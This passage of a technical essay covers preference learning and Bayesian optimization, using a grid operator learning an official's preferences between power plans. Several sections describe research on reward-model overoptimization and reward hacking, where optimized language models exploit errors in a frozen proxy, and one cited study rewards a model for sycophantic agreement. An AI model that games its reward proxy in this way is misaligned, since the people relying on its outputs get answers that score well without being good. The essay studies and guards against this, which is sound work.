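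The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because models that use the same likelihood and assume a single utility function can share the same mistake. For an official with firmly circular preferences, for example, every model would converge on the same three-way tie. Disagreement between the models is therefore a better measure of a shortage of data than of wrong assumptions.

### Conformal prediction sets

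Conformal methods replace the single predicted winner with a set of plausible answers. For each of, say, 39 random test pairs, the analyst computes one minus the probability that the model assigned to the official's answer, then takes the 36th smallest of these numbers. If it's 0.70, the set for a new pair contains every plan with a predicted probability of at least 0.30. The set has one plan if the pair is predicted at 80% to 20%, and both plans if it's predicted at 60% to 40%.

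This procedure guarantees that the sets contain the official's answer at least 90% of the time on average (36/40), even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Many sets will contain both plans if the model is poor, or if the model is good but the official's answers are noisy. The official's repeated answers can help show which is the cause.

The guarantee requires the new pairs and answers to come from the same population as the 39 test pairs, so it doesn't cover pairs that the search selects or an official who changes their mind. It is also only an average over all pairs, so the sets can fail much more often among the best plans. The sets can still help detect a change in the official's preferences or noise. If they miss seven or more of the next 20 random test answers, there has probably been such a change, because the probability of that many misses without one is about 1%.

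### Recalibration by rescaling

If the model is overconfident everywhere, the analyst can correct this by multiplying every predicted log-odds by a constant a. In the example with 50 pairs, lowering 0.90 to 0.76 requires a = 0.52, which also lowers 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.60 to 0.55. In the logistic model, this is the same as roughly halving every utility gap or doubling the noise.

*WildReward* (2026) uses a version of this called Platt scaling, which also adds a constant b to the log-odds. It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and tests them on the other half, where the ECE is below 3%. The test needs separate data because the constants usually fit the answers used to choose them better than they fit new ones. When either plan can come first, b should be zero, since swapping the plans must turn a prediction of 0.8 into 0.2. If the fitted b is not zero, the official may favour one side of the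 screen.

Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant can't change which plan has the highest utility. Gui and colleagues make the same point about any correction that preserves the order of the scores, so such a correction can't fix errors at the top of the ranking. Rescaling may not improve the search either, because expected improvement still selects the same option if the analyst multiplies the utilities and their error bars by the same factor. It's better to correct the noise in the likelihood and refit the model, because this changes the error bars relative to the utilities.

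A single constant also can't fix errors that go in different directions for different kinds of option. *CHARM* (2025) compares reward models with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. It finds that reward models overvalue some chatbots' answers relative to the votes. Correcting for this bias improved agreement with human preferences, including for chatbots that weren't used to develop the correction.

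More flexible rescaling may also leave errors. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers rewarded a language model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its accuracy stayed near 55%, but the calibration error in its worst bin grew, and rescaling with a matrix of constants didn't remove all the miscalibration.

### Recent measurements

Reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can be fairly well calibrated on benchmarks. *RewardUQ* trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware model on up to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10, and no method was consistently the best. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. Smaller models were slightly overconfident in their confident predictions. *RewardUQ* chose each model's settings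 partly for good calibration on other data, so an off-the-shelf reward model may be less well calibrated.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports larger differences on the same benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline language model | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained to predict a distribution of quality ratings | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| The same, with extra training on quality levels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

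This ECE measures whether the model correctly predicts that an answer is bad, normal or good, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for pairwise choices.

Accuracy and calibration improve together in this table. Thies and colleagues found a similar pattern across many reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark where the task is to pick the best of four answers. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there can make an otherwise good answer wrong. A high leaderboard position is some evidence that a model is well calibrated, but it doesn't replace testing the model's calibration directly.

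These benchmarks also have one accepted label per question. A reward model calibrated against such labels could still be overconfident about a single official's choices, because the official would answer some questions differently the next day.

There is much less evidence for Gaussian processes fitted to individual people. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data from five people who each touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which felt rougher and rated their confidence from one to nine. The researchers trained a model for each person on 20 pairs, tested it on the other 30, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Including the confidence ratings improved the Brier score for four of the five people. The fifth gave the highest rating 48% of the time, so that person's ratings carried little information.

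In a second test, one of the researchers made 472 choices between videos of walking robots, and confidence ratings again improved the Brier score. A better Brier score can come from better calibration or from telling the options apart more accurately, so these results don't show how well calibrated the models were. The 100 splits also reuse the same 50 answers, which makes the averages look more certain than they are. An operator who fits a Gaussian process to one official's answers can't assume that its error bars are right, and should test them on answers left out of the fit.

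## Keeping the search from exploiting errors in the utility model

Small random errors in a utility model do more harm when the search picks the plan with the highest estimated utility than they would if it picked plans at random. An estimate can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its utility. The more plans the search evaluates, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error.

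### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse this effect. Suppose every plan has a true utility of 0, and the model's estimate for each plan has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is too high:

| Number of plans | Average overestimate of the top plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
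| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

In practice, similar plans share some of their errors, which reduces the overestimate. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate for 100 plans halves to 1.25.

The overestimate also shrinks when the plans' true utilities differ more, because the best plan is then more likely to rank first on its true utility. For three plans with evenly spaced utilities, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put the average overestimate at 0.54 when neighbouring plans are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. They had originally reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. A search that narrows to plans of nearly equal utility increases the overestimate, towards the worst case in the table.

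Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It adds that when bidders have different biases, the winner's overestimate tends to come from bias as well as chance. Likewise, if the utility model consistently overrates plans that rely on household batteries, the search will fill its shortlist with them, and collecting more of the same data won't average the error out.

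Some errors are harmless, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every option by the same amount. The model still ranks the options correctly, so the search can't exploit the error.

### When Bayesian shrinkage removes the bias

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the plans' true utilities have mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the corrected estimate is

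raw estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose there are ten plans and both s and e are 1. The raw estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. On average, half of that is error, so the top plan's true utility averages 1.09. The table shows what happens if the model assumes a different error.

| Error the model assumes | Estimated utility of the top plan | True utility | Overestimate |
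|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.09 | −0.65 |

With 100 plans, a model that assumes an error of 0.5 overestimates the top plan by 1.06 instead of 0.65. But the correct model has no bias, however many plans there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove this more generally in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If each option's score is its expected utility given all the answers, and the choice depends only on those answers, then the chosen option's utility equals its score on average. Good calibration on random pairs doesn't guarantee this.

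The errors in a utility model come largely from noisy answers, so a model that understates the official's noise doesn't shrink its estimates enough. This happens even after a single answer. Suppose two unrelated plans, A and B, each have a utility with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the official picks A. If the official's noise σ is actually 1, they would pick A again 67% of the time, but a model that assumes σ is 0.5 predicts 80%.

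This could lead the operator to replace a good plan with a worse one. If the current plan has a known utility of 1.3, the model that assumes an error of 0.5 would lead the operator to switch, because it estimates the top new plan's utility at 1.74. That plan's true utility is only 1.09 on average.

The prior also has to be right. If the plans' true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the model assumes 1, it overestimates the highest-scoring of ten plans by 0.52, even if it assumes the correct error. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used both to select an option and to evaluate it. A prior fitted to random plans may be too wide for the last stage of a search, when the remaining plans are similar.

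Shrinking every estimate by the same factor makes the forecast more realistic but, like recalibration, leaves the ranking unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker needs to estimate the value of the chosen option or to choose the best one.

Shrinkage does change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and one of them is labelled 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. In a search, the estimates for unfamiliar plans with few comparisons are unreliable in the same way as the labels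 on those nine boxes.

### Asking again or freezing the model

Continuing to collect the person's choices during the search can correct an overestimate. Suppose the model puts plan F one unit above the current plan, but the official likes them equally. With σ at 0.5, the model gives the official a 92% chance of choosing F. In ten comparisons, the official has a 95% chance of picking F seven times or fewer. If the model were right, that chance would be only 4%, so the next fit should lower F's estimated utility substantially.

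Underestimates are harder to correct, because the search may never propose a plan again if the plan's error bars are too narrow. New answers can't correct a misjudgment that the official makes every time.

Many systems stop collecting human choices before optimization begins. A developer trains a reward model once, freezes it and then optimizes a chatbot against it. The chatbot can then shift towards any answer that the reward model overrates, with no new human choices to correct the error. A preference search has the same problem if the operator fits a utility model in a short session and then has a computer screen a million plans with it overnight.

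### Reward-model overoptimization

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton devised an experiment that most later work on this problem has followed. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human and labels pairs of answers. The researchers train a smaller proxy model on those labels. They then keep the proxy fixed, optimize a language model to score well on it, and can check the result against the gold model.

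Researchers measure the strength of the optimization with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the language model's answers have their original distribution and grows as the distribution moves away from it. Keeping the best of N answers gives a divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence and then fell, while the proxy's reward kept rising. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

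Optimization can make rare errors in the proxy common in the output. If the developer penalises divergence with a weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the proxy overrates 1% of answers by 3 units and rates all the others equally. The overrated answers make up 17% of the output when β is 1, and 80% when β is 0.5. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which failures optimization will amplify in robots that learn from visual reward models.

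Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared a frozen proxy with one retrained on new feedback. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest language model, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels and optimized the language model against it. With the first proxy, the gold reward became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at high divergence with every method of combining the old and new labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and the gold model remained after the fourth.

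Wolf and colleagues got the best proxies by training on all the labels so far rather than only the latest ones. That favours keeping old answers, but the gold model's preferences were fixed, so its old labels never became wrong, as an official's old answers would after a change of mind. Wolf and colleagues also did better by restarting each round from the original language model. When they continued from a model that had already exploited the proxy, it often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. Campigotto's genetic algorithm also had trouble recovering when it kept its old population.

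Aouad and colleagues measured how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held, with a slightly worse fit, when a Bradley-Terry formula generated the labels and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels.

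They also prove an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the options' true values are independent and normally distributed. If the comparisons could involve any of the options, then

gain ≤ s·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

where s is the standard deviation of the true values, K the divergence and M the number of comparisons. For 60 comparisons, the limit on the gain is 3.1 standard deviations, and for 600 it is 3.8. Beyond a divergence of about ln(2M), more optimization can't raise the limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

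The formula fits a preference search only loosely, because similar plans have similar utilities and the questions in a search aren't fixed in advance. It still suggests that an operator with 60 answers would gain little by screening a million plans instead of a few hundred. The operator would also find it hard to know how many to screen. Aouad and colleagues report the gain at the best number of candidates, but they found that number by consulting the gold model.

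Overoptimization isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis in which the true reward can rise throughout optimization, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to what the optimization favours. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimization in reinforcement learning, in direct preference optimization and in systems that only select the best of several answers, so avoiding one training method doesn't remove the problem.

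### Pessimistic estimates

A simple guard is to rate each plan by the low end of its plausible range instead of the middle. If w is the half-width of that range, the search recommends the plan with the highest value of

estimated utility − w

Plan E from the earlier example has an estimated utility of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while F has 0.7 and 0.5. With w equal to one standard deviation, E scores 0.85 and F scores 0.20. Expected improvement favoured F, but both rules can be right because they suit different decisions. Expected improvement suits choosing which plans to ask about, since a bad question wastes only a few seconds of the official's time. The score that subtracts w is better for choosing which plan to recommend, because a bad recommendation can leave a district without power.

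If every plan's true utility lies within its range, the recommended plan's utility is at most 2w below the best plan's, where w is the half-width of the best plan's range. The recommended plan's utility is at least its own lower limit, which is at least the best plan's lower limit, which is at most 2w below the best plan's utility. The bound doesn't depend on how wide the poor plans' ranges are, but the answers must include enough information about the best plan, or something similar to it, to make w small.

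Theorists call this condition coverage. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, given coverage, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The guarantee also depends on the error bars being wide enough. For 100 plans with independent errors, w has to be about 3.5 standard deviations for all the ranges to contain the true utilities at once 95% of the time. If the estimated standard deviations are half their true size, 3.5 of them equal only 1.75 true standard deviations.

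Another version takes the lowest score from several reward models. Wolf and colleagues tested this and averaging the scores. With larger reward models, both methods improved a lot, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of training one model on all the labels. With smaller reward models, averaging gave no significant gain over using only the latest one. Neither method can detect an error that all the models share.

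### Minimax regret

Taking the lowest score has another weakness when the data are comparisons. Suppose the official's answers fit two utility functions, one that weights cost more and one that weights outages more.

| Plan | Utility if cost matters more | Utility if outages matter more | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Plan C has the best worst-case utility, 0.8, but recommending it for that reason depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3 from every utility in the outage column wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it would give B the best worst case, at −2.0 against −2.2 for C.

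Minimax regret avoids this. The analyst calculates how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each utility function, then recommends the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The constant cancels because each shortfall is a difference within one function. Plan C's largest shortfall is 0.5, the smallest of any plan, so if either function is correct, the official loses at most 0.5 by accepting C.

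The set of functions has to contain the true one. The strict version of the method discards every function that contradicts any answer, so it works badly when the person's answers are noisy. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the true function remains in the set after 20 answers only 12% of the time. It's safer to discard a function only when it makes the answers as a whole much less likely than the best-fitting function does. But if the set is wide, one implausible function can determine the recommendation, because minimax regret doesn't consider how probable each function is.

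### Staying above a baseline

Operators usually have a plan already and may want a guarantee that the search won't do much worse than that plan. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, provide such a guarantee for algorithms that learn from comparisons while serving real users. They score each option by its probability of beating the best available one, so the best option scores 0.5. Under the logistic formula with a noise scale of 1, a current plan whose utility is 0.5 below the best option's scores 0.38. The algorithm adds up the score of the better option in every pair it shows, and this total must never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the current plan would have scored.

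The algorithm enforces this with a running budget:

1. It proposes an informative pair and calculates c, an upper limit on how far the pair's average utility is below the best option's. The better option in the pair then scores at least 0.5 − c/4.
2. It adds that score to the budget and subtracts (1 − α) times the current plan's score. If the budget stays at zero or above, it shows the pair.
3. Otherwise it shows the current plan with an informative partner. This is always allowed, and adds α times the current plan's score to the budget.

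The partner matters because the algorithm would learn nothing from comparing the current plan with itself. Caution can still delay the algorithm's proposed comparisons early on. With α at 5% and c at 2, a proposed pair would use 0.36 of the margin for loss and each fallback adds 0.019, so the algorithm has to fall back 19 times before it can ask about the pair.

In simulations with 50 options and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's total was required to stay at or above 95% of the current plan's total. An unconstrained algorithm dropped to 84% and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm never fell below 99%, but had 1.39 times as much regret as the unconstrained one. Always using the current plan produced 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative algorithm. Deb and colleagues tuned both learning algorithms beyond what the proofs allow, so these results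 are evidence about safety in practice but don't test the theorem.

The theorem assumes a fixed utility function with Bradley-Terry errors and requires knowing the current plan's score or bounds on it. It also counts only the better option in each pair. The other could be terrible, which matters if the operator tries both plans on real districts. If an official only compares hypothetical plans on a screen, a poor pair does no harm, and the constraint would mostly slow the search.

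### Answers that only give advice

Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, offer a guarantee that holds even if the expert deliberately gives misleading answers. In their method, CoExBO, the expert chooses between two candidate designs, such as battery electrolytes, and an experiment then measures the chosen one. The expert's choices influence which candidates come next, but this influence fades as measurements accumulate.

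The method that inspired CoExBO does this by multiplying an option's acquisition score at step t by the expert's belief that the option is the best, raised to the power γ/t. If the expert considers one option ten times as likely to be the best as another, and γ is 2, its score is boosted 10 times as much as the other's at step 2 but only 1.26 times as much at step 20. In the long run, the search behaves like Bayesian optimization without an expert. Adachi and colleagues call this a no-harm guarantee, although bad advice can still waste many of the early experiments.

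The guarantee holds because the goal is a measurable quantity, such as a battery's performance, and the expert only helps the search. An official's preferences between plans are the goal itself, so a system that gradually ignored them would have nothing left to optimize. The grid operator could still use the method for the outcome model, because engineers often have hunches about which switch settings will shorten outages, and the system can discard those that simulations or measurements contradict.

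### Regret bounds for preferential Bayesian optimization

The guards so far limit the damage from errors. A regret bound limits how far the search's options fall short of the best one, summed over all its questions, and so shows that the search eventually finds good options. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the first such bound for preferential Bayesian optimization that counts both options in every pair. Its algorithm, POP-BO, keeps every utility function whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best-fitting function's. It then asks for a comparison between the previous option and the one that could beat it by the most under any of those functions.

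Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the resulting bound as

total regret ≤ (γ_T·T)^(3/4), apart from constants and logarithmic factors

where T is the number of comparisons and γ_T measures how complicated the utility function can be. If γ_T hardly grows, halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many comparisons. Later algorithms improved the dependence on T to √T, which reduces this to about four times.

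Some of these bounds also contain a factor κ, which is large when some comparisons are so easy that the answers carry little information. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000. Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove κ from the main term of their bound and conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct measurements of reward. κ remains in a term that grows more slowly, so it can still matter in a short search.

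The proofs are of little practical use for a single official. Suppose utilities lie between −1 and 1, the official gives 60 answers, and the operator wants 95% confidence. The theorem of Xu and colleagues then requires a margin of at least 150 units of log-likelihood. But no function in that range can fall more than 128 units below the best one, so the answers remove no functions from the set. Xu and colleagues use a margin of 1 in an illustration of the method. Their algorithm matched or beat existing methods in their experiments, and those results are a better reason than the bound to use it in a short session.

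### Which guarantees survive circular or changing preferences

Nearly all of these results assume one fixed utility function, and most of them fail without it.

| Guard | Circular preferences | Preferences that change |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | Fails | Holds only if the prior describes the change correctly |
| Pessimistic estimates | Fail | Hold only if the error bars allow for the change |
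| Minimax regret | Fails | Holds if the set includes the new utility function |
| Conservative dueling bandits | Fail | Fail |
| CoExBO's no-harm guarantee | Holds for the measured goal | Holds for the measured goal |
| Regret bounds above | Fail | Fail |

Pessimism fails when preferences are circular because more answers narrow the error bars around the wrong utilities. Deb and colleagues suggest their scores could use a *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of options that beats every single option at least half the time. If three plans form a circle in which each beats the next by the same margin, the mixture picks each plan a third of the time. That may suit a website with many users, but an official is unlikely to accept a power plan chosen at random.

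Some theory allows preferences that have a clear order but don't fit a utility function. For example, the official picks A over B and B over C 76% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases with a number γ, the ratio of the stronger of the first two preferences to the third, with each measured as its distance above 50%. For the official, γ is 26/10 = 2.6. The paper's regret bound grows with γ⁸, which is about 2,000 here. The paper also requires a strict order, so it excludes circular preferences.

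When preferences change, the dueling-bandit bounds on dynamic regret apply only over thousands of comparisons. Minimax regret is easier to adapt to a short session. The analyst can include in the candidate set both the utility functions that fit the early answers and those that fit the late ones, so that the recommended plan has limited regret under both.

Comparing a new plan directly with the current one requires no utility function. If the official repeatedly chooses the new plan, that is evidence of an improvement, even if the official's other preferences are circular. But the operator should compare every candidate with the same original plan. If the official firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a system that replaces the current plan whenever another beats it will go from A to C to B and back to A, with each switch looking like an improvement. POP-BO compares each new option with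 the previous one, so it could cycle in the same way.

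## Testing the whole procedure on simulated people

Most guarantees for preference searches assume one fixed utility function, and the bounds are little help in judging a session of 60 questions. An operator can learn more by running the search on a *simulated decision maker*, a program that answers the comparisons in place of a person, using a utility function the operator chose. The operator therefore knows the best plan and can easily calculate the regret. The operator can also add faults one at a time, which is impossible with a real official.

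A full test has five steps:

1. Draw a utility function at random from a realistic range.
2. Add a fault, such as noisy answers or a change of priorities halfway through.
3. Run the search with as many questions as the real official will answer.
4. Calculate the regret of the recommended plan.
5. Repeat with many utility functions, and compare the results with the same search without the fault and with a search that asks random questions.

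Random questions are a useful baseline because a bad model can't affect which ones the official sees. If an acquisition function does no better than random questions, it adds complexity without benefit.

Many published tests leave out the second step, or add only the kind of noise that the model assumes. In *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (2015), Manuel López-Ibáñez and Joshua Knowles proposed a more demanding test, using programs that imitate human biases and inconsistencies. EMO stands for evolutionary multi-objective optimization, the family of methods that includes Campigotto's genetic algorithm. With Seyed Mahdi Shavarani, they later reported that leading EMO algorithms performed poorly when the simulated utility functions were more realistic.

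### Chosen questions against random ones

Keswani and colleagues used simulated agents to test whether *active learning*, which picks each question based on earlier answers, is worth using to learn moral preferences. The cases had 3 to 15 features, each on a scale from 1 to 10. In most tests, an agent's utility was a weighted sum of the features, with random weights between −1 and 1. The agent answered 5 to 50 questions, and the program fitted a linear model to the answers. Accuracy was the share of 1,000 new pairs on which the model and the agent agreed, averaged over 50 agents in each setting.

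They compared random questions with two active rules, each of which chose from 1,000 candidate pairs at every step. The version-space rule picks the pair with the smallest predicted utility gap. The Bayesian rule picks the pair with the most information, defined as

information = H(answer) − average H(answer) if the utility function were known

where H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer.

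Suppose the grid operator's model gives each plan a 50% chance of being chosen in two pairs. In the first pair, the plans are known to be equally good. In the second, one plan is known to be better by 1.0, but it could be either one. The version-space rule treats these pairs alike. With σ at 0.5, an official would pick the better plan in the second pair 92% of the time, so the Bayesian rule gives that pair 0.60 bits and the tie 0 bits. The Bayesian rule therefore avoids known ties, which may be why it was the more robust of the two.

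| Fault in the simulated agent | Bayesian questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| None | More accurate |
| Preferences change, 5 features | Often more accurate again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| If-then rules instead of weights | Slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
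| A few interactions between features | More accurate |
| Many features missing from the model | Little advantage |
| Response noise | More accurate, even when the noise is high |
| Preference noise | About the same at almost every level |

With no simulated faults, the version-space rule also beat random questions. It lost its advantage when response noise was high, and it recovered more slowly than the Bayesian rule after preferences changed.

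The size of a change mattered as well as its timing. Some agents dropped all their features except the most important one, others went from using one feature to using all of them, and others switched to completely new weights, which was the hardest change to recover from. When an agent kept its four most important features and dropped the rest, both active rules recovered well and continued to outperform random questions.

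These tests measured accuracy on random pairs, so the results don't translate directly into regret. Keswani and colleagues tested most faults separately and suggest combining them in future work, since a real person may give noisy answers and change their mind in the same session.

### Why active questions lose their advantage

Informative questions are often near-ties, and people answer near-ties least reliably. If two plans are equally likely to be the better one, an error-free answer supplies 1 bit of information. An answer with a 10% error rate supplies 0.53 bits, and one with a 30% error rate only 0.12. If an active rule ignores these errors, many of the questions it selects will be informative only if the answers are reliable.

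Active questions did better under response noise, probably in part because an active rule can reduce the influence of that noise by choosing pairs whose features differ a lot. Response noise has a fixed size, so if all the differences double, the utility gap doubles and the noise stays the same. Preference noise comes from the weights, so it doubles too, and choosing pairs with larger differences doesn't help.

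But the two kinds of noise weren't equally strong at the same σ. For response noise, σ is the standard deviation of an error added to the utility gap, while for preference noise it controls how much the weights vary. With five features on the scale that Keswani and colleagues describe, a σ of 2 makes about 12% of answers to random pairs wrong under response noise and about 32% under preference noise. Preference noise would produce the same 12% at a σ of about 0.5. Some of the apparent harm from preference noise may therefore come from how much noise was added rather than from its type, and a fairer test would match the error rates.

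Changing preferences cause a different problem, because the active rule uses outdated answers to choose new questions. Suppose the official wants factories supplied ahead of homes and later wants the opposite. The version-space rule looks for pairs that the old model rates as equal, where both plans favour factories to the same degree. These plans are also equal under the new preferences, so the official's answers won't reveal the change. Random questions would include pairs where one plan clearly favours factories more than the other, and the official's answers would then contradict the model. Most changes aren't complete reversals, so near-ties will reveal part of them, but a rule that asks only about near-ties is poorly suited to detecting such changes.

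Recovery is slower when there are more features. If an agent's ten feature weights change after 30 questions, the model has only 20 new answers by question 50 to learn the new weights from, and the 30 old answers still count as much as the new ones. Random questioning leaves just as many outdated answers, but the active rule's questions were selected to estimate the old weights precisely, so the model may need more new evidence to move away from them.

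None of the methods discarded old answers or gave them less weight, so these results show what happens when a system does nothing about drift. Keswani and colleagues suggest doing one or the other with some early answers, although this requires knowing that the early preferences are unstable. They also suggest comparing active rules with a fixed set of questions that were informative about earlier people. An operator who works with several officials could build such a set from what the operator already knows, and one official's early mistakes would not determine the later questions.

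An operator can ask both active and random questions. The 15 or 20 random pairs needed to check calibration can also reveal a change that the active questions would miss.

### Errors in a search for the best option

Tests that measure regret are more encouraging. Lin and colleagues simulated a decision maker who picked the worse outcome 10% of the time, a rate taken from pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, who needed 8 to 13 seconds per comparison. At that error rate, a person who saw each question twice would change their answer 18% of the time, which is near the more reliable end of the human data.

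With 75 comparisons spread over three sessions, the acquisition function EUBO (expected utility of the best option) consistently found better designs than the other methods that had to learn the utility function. Asking all 75 questions in one session worked about as well. A single session would suit busy officials, but the simulated preferences in this test never changed between sessions.

Because people err more on near-ties, Lin and colleagues also repeated four of the tests with probit noise, set to give an average error rate of 10% among the top tenth of designs. The actual error rate then depended on which questions each method asked:

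| Test problem | Lowest error rate of any method | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| DTLZ2, a standard mathematical test | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| OSY, a problem adapted from constrained design | 8.0% | 20.1% |
| Car cab design | 7.3% | 17.9% |

On OSY, the simulated person made errors on 8% of the questions from one method and 20% of those from another, a version of EUBO. The EUBO methods still did at least as well as the others on all four problems. A high error rate can mean that the search has narrowed to good options.

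Errors on near-ties also cost little. The average loss from letting a noisy official choose between two plans is the utility gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer. With σ at 0.5:

| Utility gap | Wrong answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.005 |

The loss is never more than about 0.24σ, which is 0.12 here. Lin and colleagues use a looser version of this limit to prove that, for the pair EUBO selects,

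value of the answer with noise ≥ best possible value without noise − 0.43σ

where the value of an answer is how much it raises the expected utility of the final recommendation. With σ at 0.5, the subtracted term is 0.21. If the best possible question would be worth 0.30 without noise, EUBO's question is worth at least 0.09 with it. Once no question is worth more than 0.21, the guarantee is empty, which will often happen late in a search. The expected values also come from the model's own beliefs, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that is wrong about the person.

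*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to questions with more than two options and gives a similar guarantee under noise. It also proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the expected regret shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. But it shows that the regret of a common version of expected improvement may never shrink to zero, which fits that method's poor results in the simulations by González and colleagues.

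### Higher noise and where it is set

EUBO ignores response noise when it scores a pair. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* derives an exact formula for the value of an answer that includes the noise. Including it matters most near the end of a search, when EUBO tends to pick two almost identical options close to the estimated best. With σ at 0.5, an answer about two plans that differ by 0.1 in utility gives only about 0.01 bits of information, even if the model rates each plan as equally likely to be better. Choosing pairs by the exact formula avoids this by picking options on either side of the estimated best.

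The paper tested both rules on six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs. The simulated noise made comparisons among the top 1% of options wrong 10% of the time in one test and 30% in the other. In runs of 100 questions, the exact rule beat nearly all its competitors at both noise levels. In a separate noise-free example, EUBO did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191 for the exact rule, which was too cautious because it assumed there was noise. An operator who uses the exact rule should first estimate the official's noise level.

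The paper's high-noise test is realistic for an official who seems fairly reliable on random pairs, because its 30% error rate applies only to the best options. Suppose the utilities of all plans follow a normal distribution, and the official's answers to random pairs are wrong 10% of the time. Under the probit formula, the error rate among the top 1% of plans is then nearly 30%, because those plans are much closer in utility.

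Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, tested even noisier answers. Their utility model averages eight small neural networks and assumes that improving an outcome never lowers utility. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.5 to the difference in utility between the two options. In the vehicle safety problem, utilities span only about 0.6. At the highest noise level, the simulated person would choose the better of two designs 0.2 apart only 66% of the time, and the best design over the worst 88% of the time. The Gaussian process search got much worse with this much noise, while the search with neural networks still worked reasonably well.

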